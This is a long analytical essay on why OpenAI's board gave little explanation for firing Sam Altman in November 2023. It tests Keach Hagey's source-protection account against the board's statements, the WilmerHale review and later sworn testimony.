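# Keach Hagey's account of why OpenAI's board did not explain firing Sam Altman

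## What OpenAI's board said when it fired Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board said he had not been candid with it but gave almost no details. Altman got his job back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, reports in *The Optimist* (2025), her book about Altman, and in an excerpt in the Journal that the directors kept quiet partly because details would have exposed the executives who had supplied the evidence. The main ones were Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. Testing that account requires knowing how much the board did say, which was a little more than people tend to remember.

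### A nonprofit in charge of a company

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it restructured so that it could raise money from investors. By November 2023 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion but had no seat on the board. The company was then reportedly worth $80 billion, according to the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*. The nonprofit remained the controlling shareholder (Newsday, 2023), so its directors had the final say over the whole business, including who ran it.

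OpenAI's bylaws of January 2016 let a majority of directors add or remove board members, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, which described the board as answerable only to itself. AIPressRoom's *How OpenAI’s Bizarre Structure Gave 4 People the Power*, a repost of a Wired article, says the directors could remove a fellow director at any time, without notice and with or without cause.

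The board had six members that November. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the chairman and president, worked at OpenAI. The other three were independent directors who held no equity in the company: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They needed a fourth vote for a majority, and Sutskever's allowed them to remove Altman as chief executive and director, and Brockman as chairman.

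### The statements of 17 to 19 November

In its announcement that Friday, OpenAI (2023) gave its reason for the firing in two sentences. After a "deliberative review process", the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its work, and it no longer had confidence in his ability to lead. One line thanked him for his contributions, and most of the rest covered OpenAI's mission and the succession. Murati would serve as interim CEO, and the praise for her was longer than the case against Altman. Brockman would lose his position as chair but keep his job at the company, though he quit soon afterwards.

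The charge was serious but narrow. "Consistently" implies a pattern, and Altman had allegedly misled the directors, not customers or investors. The announcement did not say what he had been less than candid about. Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking* noted that departing executives usually get faint praise, silence or a euphemism about spending more time with their families. Many observers took the board's bluntness as a sign that something bigger lay behind the firing. Investors knew no more than anyone else. Microsoft learned of the decision one minute before the public did, other investors found out from social media, and the board told them nothing further over the weekend.

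The best-known remark about the firing, that it involved no "malfeasance", came from management, not the board. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, wrote it in a message to staff on Saturday 18 November, which Axios printed in full in *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023). Lightcap wrote that the announcement had taken "us all by surprise" and that he and his colleagues had since had several conversations with the board. Based on these conversations, he said the firing was not due to malfeasance or anything to do with OpenAI's financial, business, safety, or security and privacy practices. He attributed it to "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board".

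Lightcap was passing on what he had gathered from the directors, and he was hardly neutral, since he told staff in the same message that management shared their concerns about the process. He also softened the charge by describing a breakdown in communication, which could be anybody's fault, when "not consistently candid" had put the fault with Altman. Staff now had an assurance that no scandal lay behind the firing, but they still had no explanation for it.

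Sutskever went further on Sunday 19 November, when he gave employees two examples, which Business Insider reported the next day. He said Altman had assigned the same project to two people and had told two directors different things about a colleague.

These examples were weak support for dismissing a chief executive. The first has no evident link to the charge, since it concerns how Altman managed his staff, not what he told the board, and plenty of managers assign two people to the same problem. The second fits the charge, but Sutskever's listeners could not tell a deception from a change of mind or a difference of emphasis without knowing who the colleague was and what each director had heard.

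Any two examples might have sounded thin. The person familiar with the board's thinking who spoke to Axios that week said no one incident had led to the firing, only a growing sense among the majority that they could not trust Altman to be fully candid. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz interviewed more than a hundred people for a 2026 New Yorker investigation and came to a similar view. Marantz said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that they had found no smoking gun, but an accumulation of small, detailed patterns of behaviour. Altman attributed the trait his critics describe to conflict aversion and a wish to please people, and told Farrow that he had to some extent moved past it. Because a few anecdotes can't easily show such a pattern, the directors would probably have had to disclose much of their evidence to convince anyone.

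On Sunday evening, staff received a memo bearing the names of all four directors. The New York Times' *OpenAI board stands by decision to force Sam Altman out* (2023) quoted from it. The directors called the firing "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI" and said Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency in his interactions with the board" had undermined its ability to supervise the company. The memo was firmer than Friday's announcement, and "behavior" could cover more than candour, but the Times noted that the board cited no specific incidents.

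The same memo introduced a new interim CEO, Emmett Shear, formerly of the streaming site Twitch, who replaced Murati after two days. Shear wrote that he had checked the board's reasoning before he took the job, and that it had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". Yet according to DeepLearning.AI's *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, he then threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing. If both accounts are right, the board had told Shear why it fired Altman without showing him the evidence.

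With so little information, people guessed at the reason for the firing. Some thought the quarrel was about safety, since employees had been arguing over whether OpenAI was developing its technology carefully enough. Others suspected a technical breakthrough. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) reported, citing two unnamed people, that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. It also described Q* (pronounced "Q-Star"), a project whose model could solve grade-school mathematics problems. Reuters had not seen the letter, and its sources called it one item in a longer list of grievances. Still others saw a power grab. At a staff meeting after the firing, employees asked Sutskever whether it amounted to a coup, and according to press reports he was worried about his own shrinking role.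 The evidence for the first two theories was poor even then. Lightcap and Shear had both ruled out safety in some form, though neither had taken part in the decision, and the Axios source denied that any recent leap in capability had prompted the firing. The power-grab theory was harder to dismiss because it depended on the directors' motives, and the directors were saying almost nothing.

### The WilmerHale review

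The only formal inquiry began after Altman's return. Farrow writes that the directors who had fired him demanded it as a condition of leaving. A committee of two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw it, and Farrow says Altman had helped to install them. In an update to OpenAI's (2023) notice of Altman's return, Taylor announced on 8 December 2023 that they had chosen two lawyers from the firm WilmerHale. The lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board.

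In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the WilmerHale review. The lawyers found that a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman had led to the firing. They found that it had not resulted from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and partners. The directors had believed that removing Altman would ease internal management problems, and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. They had acted within their "broad discretion", but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

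That last phrase does not mean that the firing was wrong, because conduct can justify a dismissal without requiring one. Amanda Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, read the review as finding that the board should not have fired him. The lawyers judged that the announcement of 17 November had accurately recounted the board's decision and its reasons, but they also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. This is consistent with the "deliberative review process" described in the announcement only if the phrase meant that the directors had deliberated among themselves.

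The summary added very little about why the board had fired Altman, which the public had been asking since November. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) quoted Taylor telling reporters that it was "simply a breakdown in trust between the board and Mr. Altman". Gerut observed that OpenAI did not explain what caused the loss of trust or how it had led to the firing. The review did narrow the possible explanations, because it drew on documents that outsiders had never seen and contradicted the theories about safety and a breakthrough. But readers had to rely on a summary of it issued by the company, which Altman was running again.

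No fuller explanation followed, although Shear had promised staff an independent investigator and a full report when he took over as interim CEO. OODA Loop wrote in March 2024 that the lawyers had submitted a report which OpenAI chose not to publish. Farrow contradicted this in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, an interview from April 2026. He said that he and Marantz had confirmed that the findings were delivered only in oral briefings, and that the only thing made public was a press release of about 800 words. He contrasted this with WilmerHale's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which produced hundreds of published pages. Farrow's account deserves more weight because he and Marantz investigated this point, while OODA Loop's item was a brief digest of the day's news. Altman told Farrow he believed that everyone who joined the board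 afterwards had received a briefing, but a person with direct knowledge of the matter told Farrow that this was untrue.

### What the board left unexplained

In May 2026 Altman testified in Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders. He called the firing an "incredible betrayal" and said, as Quartz (2026) reported, that the board had offered him little justification beyond the claim that he had been less than forthcoming. Although Altman was on the other side of the dispute from the directors, his account matches what they told everyone else.

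It is therefore slightly too strong to say that the board never explained the firing. The directors gave a reason on the Friday and repeated it on the Sunday, and Sutskever gave two examples that were too weak to support it. During the crisis they withheld their evidence, above all the document of complaints and screenshots about Altman that Sutskever had written for the independent directors that autumn. Toner did not speak about the firing at length in public until an interview in May 2024, when Altman had been back in charge for six months (Fortune, 2024).

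## What Hagey reports about the board's evidence and its sources

The Wall Street Journal published the excerpt from Hagey's book, *The Optimist*, on 28 March 2025, sixteen months after the firing. It set out far more of the evidence against Altman than the directors had released when they fired him. Publishers Weekly called the book the first major biography of Altman. Hagey drew on about 250 interviews for the book, several of them with Altman. Al-Sibai reports in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* that Hagey relied on dozens of interviews with insiders for the story of the firing.

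At his deposition in Musk v. Altman on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said he had not spoken to Hagey for the excerpt and did not know who had. Much of the deposition is online as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. Lawyers also read him two of her sentences about his state of mind. He agreed that he had been waiting for the board to change in a way that would let it replace Altman, but not that he had expected employees to cheer the firing. He had thought they would not feel strongly either way. Hagey was somewhat wrong about his expectations, which is reasonable for a reporter relying on other people's accounts of him. Her explanation of the board's silence is also a claim about what people were thinking, so it calls for the same caution.

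### Which source the directors felt they had to protect

Hagey writes, in a passage quoted by the blogger Manton Reece, that the directors felt they "couldn't divulge" Murati's part in supplying some of their most detailed evidence of Altman's "management failings". They had counted on Murati to calm employees while they looked for a new chief executive, but she led a revolt against them instead.

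Hagey names only one executive there, and she is writing about evidence of bad management rather than everything the directors held against Altman. According to TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit*, an AI-drafted and human-edited write-up of a podcast interview with her, she said both executives brought evidence to the board. That doesn't show that the directors kept quiet for the sake of both. In *OpenAI #12*, a long commentary on the excerpt, the blogger thezvi took Hagey to mean that they stayed quiet largely to protect Murati.

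Sutskever also had less to hide, because he was a director who had voted for the firing and was defending it to employees within two days. The directors could still have wanted to conceal his memo, but he testified that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, so publishing it would probably have exposed her too. Hagey's claim is therefore mainly about Murati, and extends to Sutskever only because he built much of his case from her material.

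### How the evidence reached the independent directors

Murati had put her complaints in writing more than a year before the firing. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, describes a document dated 30 September 2022, which Murati apparently gave to Altman. She wrote that constant panic about projects and people "generates chaos and churn", and that pressure to change priorities kept the company from focusing. She asked Altman to bring his concerns about her work to her directly, because hearing them from others undermined the company's leadership. In the passages Field quotes, Murati does not accuse Altman of lying. The Sutskever memo later included a screenshot of a review of Altman by Murati, but it is unclear whether this was the same document.

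Murati's complaints reached the board about a year later. According to Al-Sibai's summary of Hagey, Sutskever called Toner soon after the directors learned that Altman owned OpenAI's startup fund. He did not say what was on his mind, but suggested that she talk to Murati. Murati then told Toner about Altman's management. She said that for weeks he had brought a human resources representative to their one-to-one meetings, until she promised not to share certain information with the board. Sutskever told Toner about his own concerns only after that conversation. Toner gave a shorter but compatible account at the trial in May 2026. She said it started with a conversation in which Sutskever raised serious concerns about Altman (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over*).

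Sutskever testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it had not seemed feasible until a series of departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He had also discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof of alleged* (2026), and if that is right, she did more than answer a director's questions.

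The independent directors had some reason to be wary of Sutskever. He testified that he had discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board, and had at one point expressed support for her leaving. Al-Sibai, again summarising Hagey, writes that the directors told Sutskever they had worried he might be a spy testing their loyalty. This may be why they wanted documents. Sutskever recalled that one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots, and he wrote the memo in reply. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever thought Altman should be dismissed.

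Sutskever sent the memo only to the three independent directors, using a form of disappearing email, because he feared it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". He had probably shown Murati the final version, though he could not remember for certain, and he had shown it to nobody else at OpenAI. Al-Sibai writes that both Sutskever and Murati sent files to the directors. Sutskever described only his own part, and his first-hand testimony is more reliable on that point.

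The memo was 52 pages long according to the deposition, but Farrow and Marantz's New Yorker investigation of April 2026 drew on about 70 pages of Sutskever's memos, according to *New Yorker published a major investigation into Sam Altman and OpenAI today*, a post by the Reddit user Altruistic-Top9919. The two figures probably count different things. Sutskever also sent the board a similar memo about Brockman, which could account for the other 18 or so pages. Farrow and Marantz refer to memos about both men in a passage quoted in the blog post *The New Yorker Profiles Sam Altman*. The length of the Brockman memo was not established at the deposition, where Musk's lawyers complained that they had never received it.

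Sutskever had checked little of the memo, which is a bigger problem than its page count. For a passage about Altman's time at the startup incubator Y Combinator, he relied on Murati's account of her conversation with Lightcap and never asked Lightcap about it. He suggested in the memo that the directors might talk to other employees, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he did not know whether anyone had. When asked why he had not approached several of the people he named, he said it had not occurred to him. He also said he had "fully believed" what Murati told him.

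Some of the memo was first-hand. Sutskever said Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Toner had also spoken to Murati directly, so the directors did not depend on Sutskever to relay everything. But for much of the memo, two executives were vouching for events that only Murati had witnessed. This made the case weaker if she was mistaken, and the directors could hardly present that evidence without people working out that it came from her.

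### Where each allegation came from

The memo did not include everything the directors held against Altman. The best guide to which incidents mattered to them is McCauley's deposition, excerpted in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), a selection from court documents unsealed in January 2026. When a lawyer asked her about six incidents, she agreed that each had contributed to the board's concerns. The lawyer chose the incidents, so the list may be incomplete. For example, it omits the startup fund, which both Hagey and Toner describe. The table below includes the six incidents and the fund. The "joint safety board" was a committee that OpenAI ran with Microsoft to review new models before release.

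| Allegation against Altman | How the independent directors learned of it | Support under oath |
|---|---|---|
| He did not tell the board before releasing ChatGPT | Toner saw screenshots on Twitter | Toner, McCauley |
| He did not disclose that he owned the startup fund | D'Angelo asked about it after a dinner conversation | Toner |
| He said the joint safety board had approved three GPT-4 enhancements, when it had approved one | He told the board; Toner later found out otherwise | McCauley |
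| He dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board | They took part in the discussions | Toner, McCauley |
| He did not disclose a GPT-4 test in India that had skipped safety review | Unclear | McCauley |
| He misreported the legal department's view on reviewing GPT-4 Turbo | Murati's screenshots | Murati, McCauley |
| He falsely said McCauley wanted Toner off the board | Altman told Sutskever; McCauley denied it | McCauley |

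Four of the seven came from the directors' own dealings with Altman or the company, most clearly the startup fund. Toner testified that D'Angelo was at a dinner where founders and investors asked him how the fund was structured and whether it created conflicts of interest. He emailed the board to find out, and in the exchange the directors learned that Altman owned the fund. This troubled them partly because Altman sat on the board as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's excerpt by the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the fund at $175 million and reports Altman's reply that he did not benefit from it. According to thezvi, he also said the arrangement was temporary and made for tax reasons.

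Toner's deposition describes another episode for which the board did not need an executive as a source. In April 2023 Altman emailed the board to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large, because Quora offered a product that used language models from several companies. Toner thought this did not meet the board's agreed standard, which ruled out close involvement with a company training its own competing models. Brockman then gave a different reason, that having a customer on the board was causing communication problems inside OpenAI. Toner said Altman agreed to try to resolve those problems with D'Angelo, but she later found he had never really tried. She concluded that Altman and Brockman had been "searching for an excuse". That is her interpretation of their motives, but she had read the emails and taken part in a call about the matter.

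The GPT-4 Turbo allegation differs because it started with Murati. She said Altman told her that the legal department had decided the new model did not need to go before the safety board. She checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's (Shopifreaks, *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath that CEO Sam Altman*, 2026). Asked under oath whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, 2026). McCauley confirmed that the directors had seen screenshots about the allegation.

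The screenshots are evidence that the two accounts differed, but they can't show whether Altman lied or misunderstood what a lawyer had told him. Sutskever couldn't settle this either. He had never spoken to Kwon, and conceded that he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed a safety review for the model. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", but also that he had learned nothing that changed his view.

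Only the allegation about Toner's seat began with Sutskever. According to thezvi's account of the excerpt, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board because of an article Toner had written. Sutskever knew what Altman had told him, but only McCauley knew it was false, so the directors could establish the falsehood by comparing notes. The independent directors therefore got this evidence at least as much from a fellow director as from an executive. It is also stronger evidence than the GPT-4 Turbo story because McCauley, whom Altman allegedly misquoted, has since supported it under oath. Hagey called it the most egregious of the alleged lies, thezvi writes, and it fits the board's public charge better than anything else in the table.

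According to *The New Yorker Profiles Sam Altman*, Altman seemed unable to remember much when Farrow and Marantz, writing for the New Yorker, asked him about such accusations.

### What was known before Hagey, and what witnesses have confirmed

Some of what Hagey reports was already public. In March 2024, shortly before OpenAI published its summary of the WilmerHale review, the New York Times reported that Murati and Sutskever had both been major sources of the information that drove the board to act, which Murati denied. *OpenAI Part 5*, an episode of the Bloomberg podcast Foundering, had also reported part of the allegation about Toner's seat. It said Altman had claimed that a director thought Toner had "obviously got to go", when that director was in fact on Toner's side. Hagey added details of who had told what to whom, and a reason for the directors' reluctance to explain themselves.

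Sworn testimony has since established that such sources existed. Sutskever confirmed that he wrote the memo and that Murati supplied most or all of its screenshots, and Toner said that the two executives' concerns had materially advanced the board's own. These witnesses all took part in the events and may want to justify what they did. But Sutskever also had some financial reason to go easy on OpenAI's chief executive. He testified that he still had a stake in the company and that it was probably paying his legal fees.

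Murati's testimony, played in court in May 2026, supports the substance of what she had passed on. Asked whether Altman had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she said "not always", and she agreed that he had undermined her and pitted executives against one another. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among* (2026) quotes her as saying that her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". But she also described her concerns as "completely management related", in testimony that Field quotes. That description matches Hagey's phrase about management failings, but it fits less closely with the board's announcement of 17 November, which accused Altman of misleading the directors, not his executives.

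## Whether protecting sources explains the silence

Hagey's explanation is an inference in four steps. Executives gave the directors their most detailed evidence; publishing it would have revealed who those executives were; the executives had reason to fear what Altman would do if he found out; and so the directors kept the evidence to themselves. Executives did supply much of the evidence, and publishing it would probably have exposed them. It is less certain that the executives were afraid, or that the directors kept quiet for that reason.

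### Whether the executives had something to fear

Reports that staff were afraid predate Hagey's book. *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions*, a December 2023 Bloomberg article carried by The Star, said that some senior executives had told the board about their problems with Altman. A person familiar with the directors' thinking added that employees approached board members warily, "scared of potential repercussions" if Altman learned that they had spoken against him. So the directors' side did not come up with this claim after Murati's role became public. But the anonymous source may also have spoken to Hagey, in which case the two reports do not corroborate each other.

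The two executives' behavior at the time fits the claim. Sutskever took care to hide his memo from Altman. Hagey reports that Murati had promised Altman she would keep certain information from the board. If so, she probably broke that promise when she talked to Toner, which would have given her a specific reason to worry.

An OpenAI spokesperson, however, told Bloomberg that the senior leadership team had unanimously asked for Altman's return, and called him a chief executive "open to different points of view". The unanimity is weak evidence that executives did not fear Altman, because those who did had as much reason to back his return as those who admired him. Murati's later career is better evidence. She stayed at OpenAI until late 2024, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), so there was no swift reprisal, although she had also helped Altman get his job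 back.

Fear of Altman could still have mattered after the board fired him. He could no longer demote anyone, but he still had allies. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the directors had heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been an "evil coup". Any executive who had supplied the evidence would have been an easy target for the resulting anger.

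The directors also needed Murati, as interim CEO, to calm the staff, and she could hardly have done that once people knew she had helped bring Altman down. So the directors may have been protecting their succession plan as well as their source.

### What the directors could have published

The directors could have explained much of their case against Altman, including the startup fund and the launch of ChatGPT, without using anything Murati or Sutskever had told them. Toner's deposition, as Heath quotes it, adds another example. She said Altman wanted to give Will Hurd, a politician he expected to return to the board, a campaign contribution that she believed was several hundred thousand dollars. He dropped the idea after Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo told him it seemed very inappropriate. Toner saw the proposal as a sign of "total disregard for the board's independence".

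The best reply is that such incidents look minor when taken one at a time. According to Fortune, Toner said in her May 2024 interview that Altman could always produce an "innocuous-sounding explanation", and he had one for the fund. Even the ChatGPT episode might not have persuaded many people. Toner testified that she was not surprised to learn of the launch from Twitter, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). But Shivon Zilis, another former director, told the court that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern". Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she has four children with Musk.

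The directors had an even better example in the allegation that Altman had misquoted McCauley to try to get Toner off the board. People familiar with the talks over his return told Bloomberg that Altman had offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting directors' views while he lobbied for a director's removal. Altman knew what he had said and to whom, so the directors had no source to hide from him on this point. But one person said the directors worried that an apology for one incident would make that incident sound like the only reason for the firing. An OpenAI spokesperson said the account of Altman's conversations with directors "significantly differs from Sam's recollection".

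If the report of the offer is accurate, source protection can't be the whole explanation, though it may be part of it. The directors thought that describing a single incident would misrepresent their case, and they couldn't give a full account without exposing Murati, who had supplied much of the rest.

The board could also have said that senior executives had complained, without naming them. McCauley did something like this in her testimony. She said the board had "buckets of concerns" about Altman: his resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from OpenAI's senior leadership. Toner also mentioned two executives in her May 2024 interview without naming them, but the New York Times had already named both, so leaving out their names did not protect them. In November 2023, the same words would have led people to try to identify the executives from a handful of candidates, and Murati would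 have been an obvious guess.

Protecting Sutskever explains much less of the silence, since his part in the firing was soon public and his memo was sensitive mainly because it would have led people to Murati. By Monday morning, Murati had texted Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that Sutskever had signed the staff's petition. Sutskever later testified that he withdrew his support for the firing because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed. Changing his position for that reason did not retract his accusations, but the directors would have struggled to rely in public on a memo whose author now wanted Altman back.

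### What Murati knew, and when

In thezvi's summary of Hagey's excerpt, the directors did not tell Murati why they had fired Altman, even when they asked her to become interim CEO. He says that wanting to protect her does not explain why they "couldn't say this to Murati herself".

Text messages that became public at the trial, more than a year after thezvi wrote, show that the directors did tell Murati their reasons before the weekend was over. She told Altman that they had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". Field places this part of the exchange at around 2:30 on Monday morning, 20 November, but it was probably still Sunday evening in California. Murati also wrote that the board wanted a new chief executive, whom she called a "rando twitch guy", in place "tonight". The directors introduced Shear to the staff on Sunday evening, so she must have written this before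 then, and Field's times may come from a clock in another time zone.

If thezvi's summary is also right, the directors explained themselves to Murati sometime between Friday and Sunday evening. By then it was probably too late to win her over. In the same run of 78 messages, she confirmed to Altman that D'Angelo knew she had rehired him.

Murati must have known something about the board's reasons on Friday, because so much of the Sutskever memo came from her. She may not have known which complaints had decided the matter, or how much her own had counted. The directors could have told her that in private without putting her at risk, so thezvi's objection stands on this point. Source protection can explain why they did not tell the staff, but a delay in telling Murati looks more like poor planning.

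Toner blames Murati for what happened next. In testimony that Field quotes, she said Murati was "strikingly unsupportive" after the firing and seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in their decision. Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow", Toner said, and had not realised that "she was the wind". According to Toner, Murati did not want to serve as interim CEO unless the board could "legitimize" the firing, and did not seem to understand, "either willfully or not", that she had a pivotal part to play in legitimizing it.

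This is the closest any director comes in the published testimony to supporting Hagey's explanation. Toner did not say the directors kept quiet for Murati's sake, but her complaint makes most sense if she thought Murati should be the one to disclose her own role and was waiting for her to do so.

The obvious course would have been to ask Murati for permission. Field does not report that the directors asked or that she refused. Murati did refuse something similar when she told Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that she was not putting her name on what seems to have been the directors' Sunday statement. In the messages to Altman that Field quotes, she told him that the directors had reasons, but not what they were or that some had come from her.

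Once Murati had sided with Altman, the directors no longer needed her to calm anyone, and naming her as a source might even have helped them, but they still did not name her. Either they felt bound to keep her confidence whatever she did, or they had other reasons for saying nothing.

### Other reasons for keeping quiet

The only reason the board gave publicly for its silence was that an independent investigation was under way. It gave this reason in December 2023, Bloomberg reported, when D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors still on the board. Toner seems to have waited for the same investigation to end. When she shared her May 2024 interview, she called it her first long one since the investigation had closed. The investigation explains the silence in the months after Altman's return, but not in the five days before it, when the investigation had not begun.

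Fear of a lawsuit is a plausible reason for the board's silence, but the evidence for it is indirect. In December 2023 Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the company had used an "intimidation tactic" to get her to restore Altman, according to Fortune (2023). It is only an inference that this pressure also made the directors careful about what they said in public. Altman was also worried about being sued. He texted Murati that he did not know what to do if the directors were "ramped up for crazy lawsuits against me".

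It is not known whether lawyers advised the directors to say little, because any legal advice they received has not become public. AIChief's *Still Watching Tasha McCauley's Deposition?*, a short item based on The Verge's trial coverage, suggests that the board received poor legal guidance and calls it an open question whether the board sought any. Toner had already answered that question in her May 2024 interview, when she said the directors had told almost nobody in advance except their legal team. Most lawyers would have warned against publicly accusing a named person of lying, especially based on a memo that its author had barely checked.

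The directors also had reason to say little because they were discussing Altman's return, and they could not easily publish a case against a man they might soon reappoint. Bloomberg's sources said that Altman and the board "jockeyed over what to say publicly and when", and that he pushed for a statement absolving him of wrongdoing, which the directors would not give. Altman also asked Murati why the board had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". No director has publicly given the talks as a reason for the silence, but this explanation fits the timing well.

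Sutskever, one of the directors, says in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* that the process before the firing was rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". He was not talking about the public statements, but the two problems are related. Field and Lopatto (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, report that the board did not hear from Altman or Brockman, pull their personnel files, or consult Microsoft or other investors before deciding. Nadella testified that when he got no details about the firing, he thought the board was "sort of amateur city" (Lopatto, 2026).

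One of Bloomberg's sources said the directors had not expected staff to rally to Altman so quickly. They were therefore unlikely to have prepared a defence of the firing, which probably explains Friday's thin announcement better than any wish to protect Murati. This explanation is less convincing for Sunday evening, when the directors could see that they were losing the staff but wrote to them again without citing a single incident. Concern for Murati, the talks with Altman and legal caution all explain that omission better.

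The published testimony does not show how much weight each reason carried. In the parts of their depositions that Heath and The Verge's reporters relay, neither Toner nor McCauley says why the board withheld its evidence. The lawyers in Musk v. Altman had little reason to ask. Musk's side wanted to show that Altman could not be trusted. His lawyer Steven Molo told the jury in his closing argument that the defendants "cannot win" if jurors did not believe Altman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. When OpenAI's lawyers asked about the firing, they asked mainly about the board's process.

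### How the executives and Altman have responded

Both executives disputed the March 2024 New York Times report that named them as sources. Murati told staff that she had never gone to the board with feedback about Altman. She said that she had given it when directors asked and that Altman already knew all of it. A lawyer for Sutskever denied that he had approached the board.

Murati's reply is compatible with most of what has come out since. In Hagey's account, Sutskever suggested that Toner talk to Murati, so Murati may not have approached the board first. Altman also apparently received her written complaints in 2022. If he knew everything she told the directors, they had less to protect than Hagey suggests. But he could have known that Murati was unhappy with him without knowing that she had given the directors screenshots to use against him.

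The denial on Sutskever's behalf is harder to reconcile with the testimony. Toner testified that the whole process started when he contacted her with serious concerns. The lawyer may have meant only that the independent directors had asked for the memo, as Sutskever later testified they had.

The denials also partly support Hagey's account. Four months after Altman's return, neither executive wanted to be seen as the board's informant, which suggests that they would have been at least as reluctant to be exposed during the crisis.

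Murati has since criticised the board for the silence that concealed her role. She testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and had not been transparent about the firing. In June 2026 she told a Bloomberg conference that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly. She also testified that her problems with Altman continued after he came back. The complaints could have been justified even if the firing was a mistake. But Murati could have supplied some of the missing transparency herself, as Toner pointed out.

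Altman has mostly avoided discussing the details. In December 2023 he told Bloomberg that he did not want "to go into exactly what happened". After the WilmerHale review, Taylor said OpenAI's new board had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders (Fortune, 2024). At the trial in May 2026, Molo asked Altman whether he was trustworthy. "I believe so," he replied, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Asked whether he always told the truth, he said, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not."

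Altman also testified that the board had given him little justification for firing him. This would be expected if Hagey is right, because the directors had the most reason to hide Murati's role from him. It would also be expected if the board was being legally cautious or had not prepared its case.

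## How the lack of an explanation helped bring Altman back

The directors had counted on Murati to keep employees calm, but within two days she was working to bring Altman back, and within five he had returned. The lack of an explanation contributed to his return at several points, but so did a pending share sale, Microsoft's offer of jobs and Altman's own efforts.

### From the firing to Shear's appointment

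The board announced the firing around noon California time on Friday 17 November. OpenAI's management team learned of it from the public announcement, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, so most of the people staff would ask for an explanation knew no more than the staff did. By the end of the day, Brockman and three senior researchers had resigned.

According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes at one meeting to either explain why they had fired Altman or resign, and said the executive team would quit otherwise. The directors evidently did not satisfy them, because executives were still pressing the board to resign on Sunday.

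This ultimatum is the best evidence in Hagey's account that the silence did damage, because the executives were offering the directors a way to stay on if they explained themselves. The offer may not have been sincere, since executives who had already made up their minds could have set the same deadline to make the board look at fault. Murati's part in it is odd because she was demanding reasons that she had partly supplied. To answer in full, the directors would have had to tell the other executives that Murati had given the board evidence against Altman.

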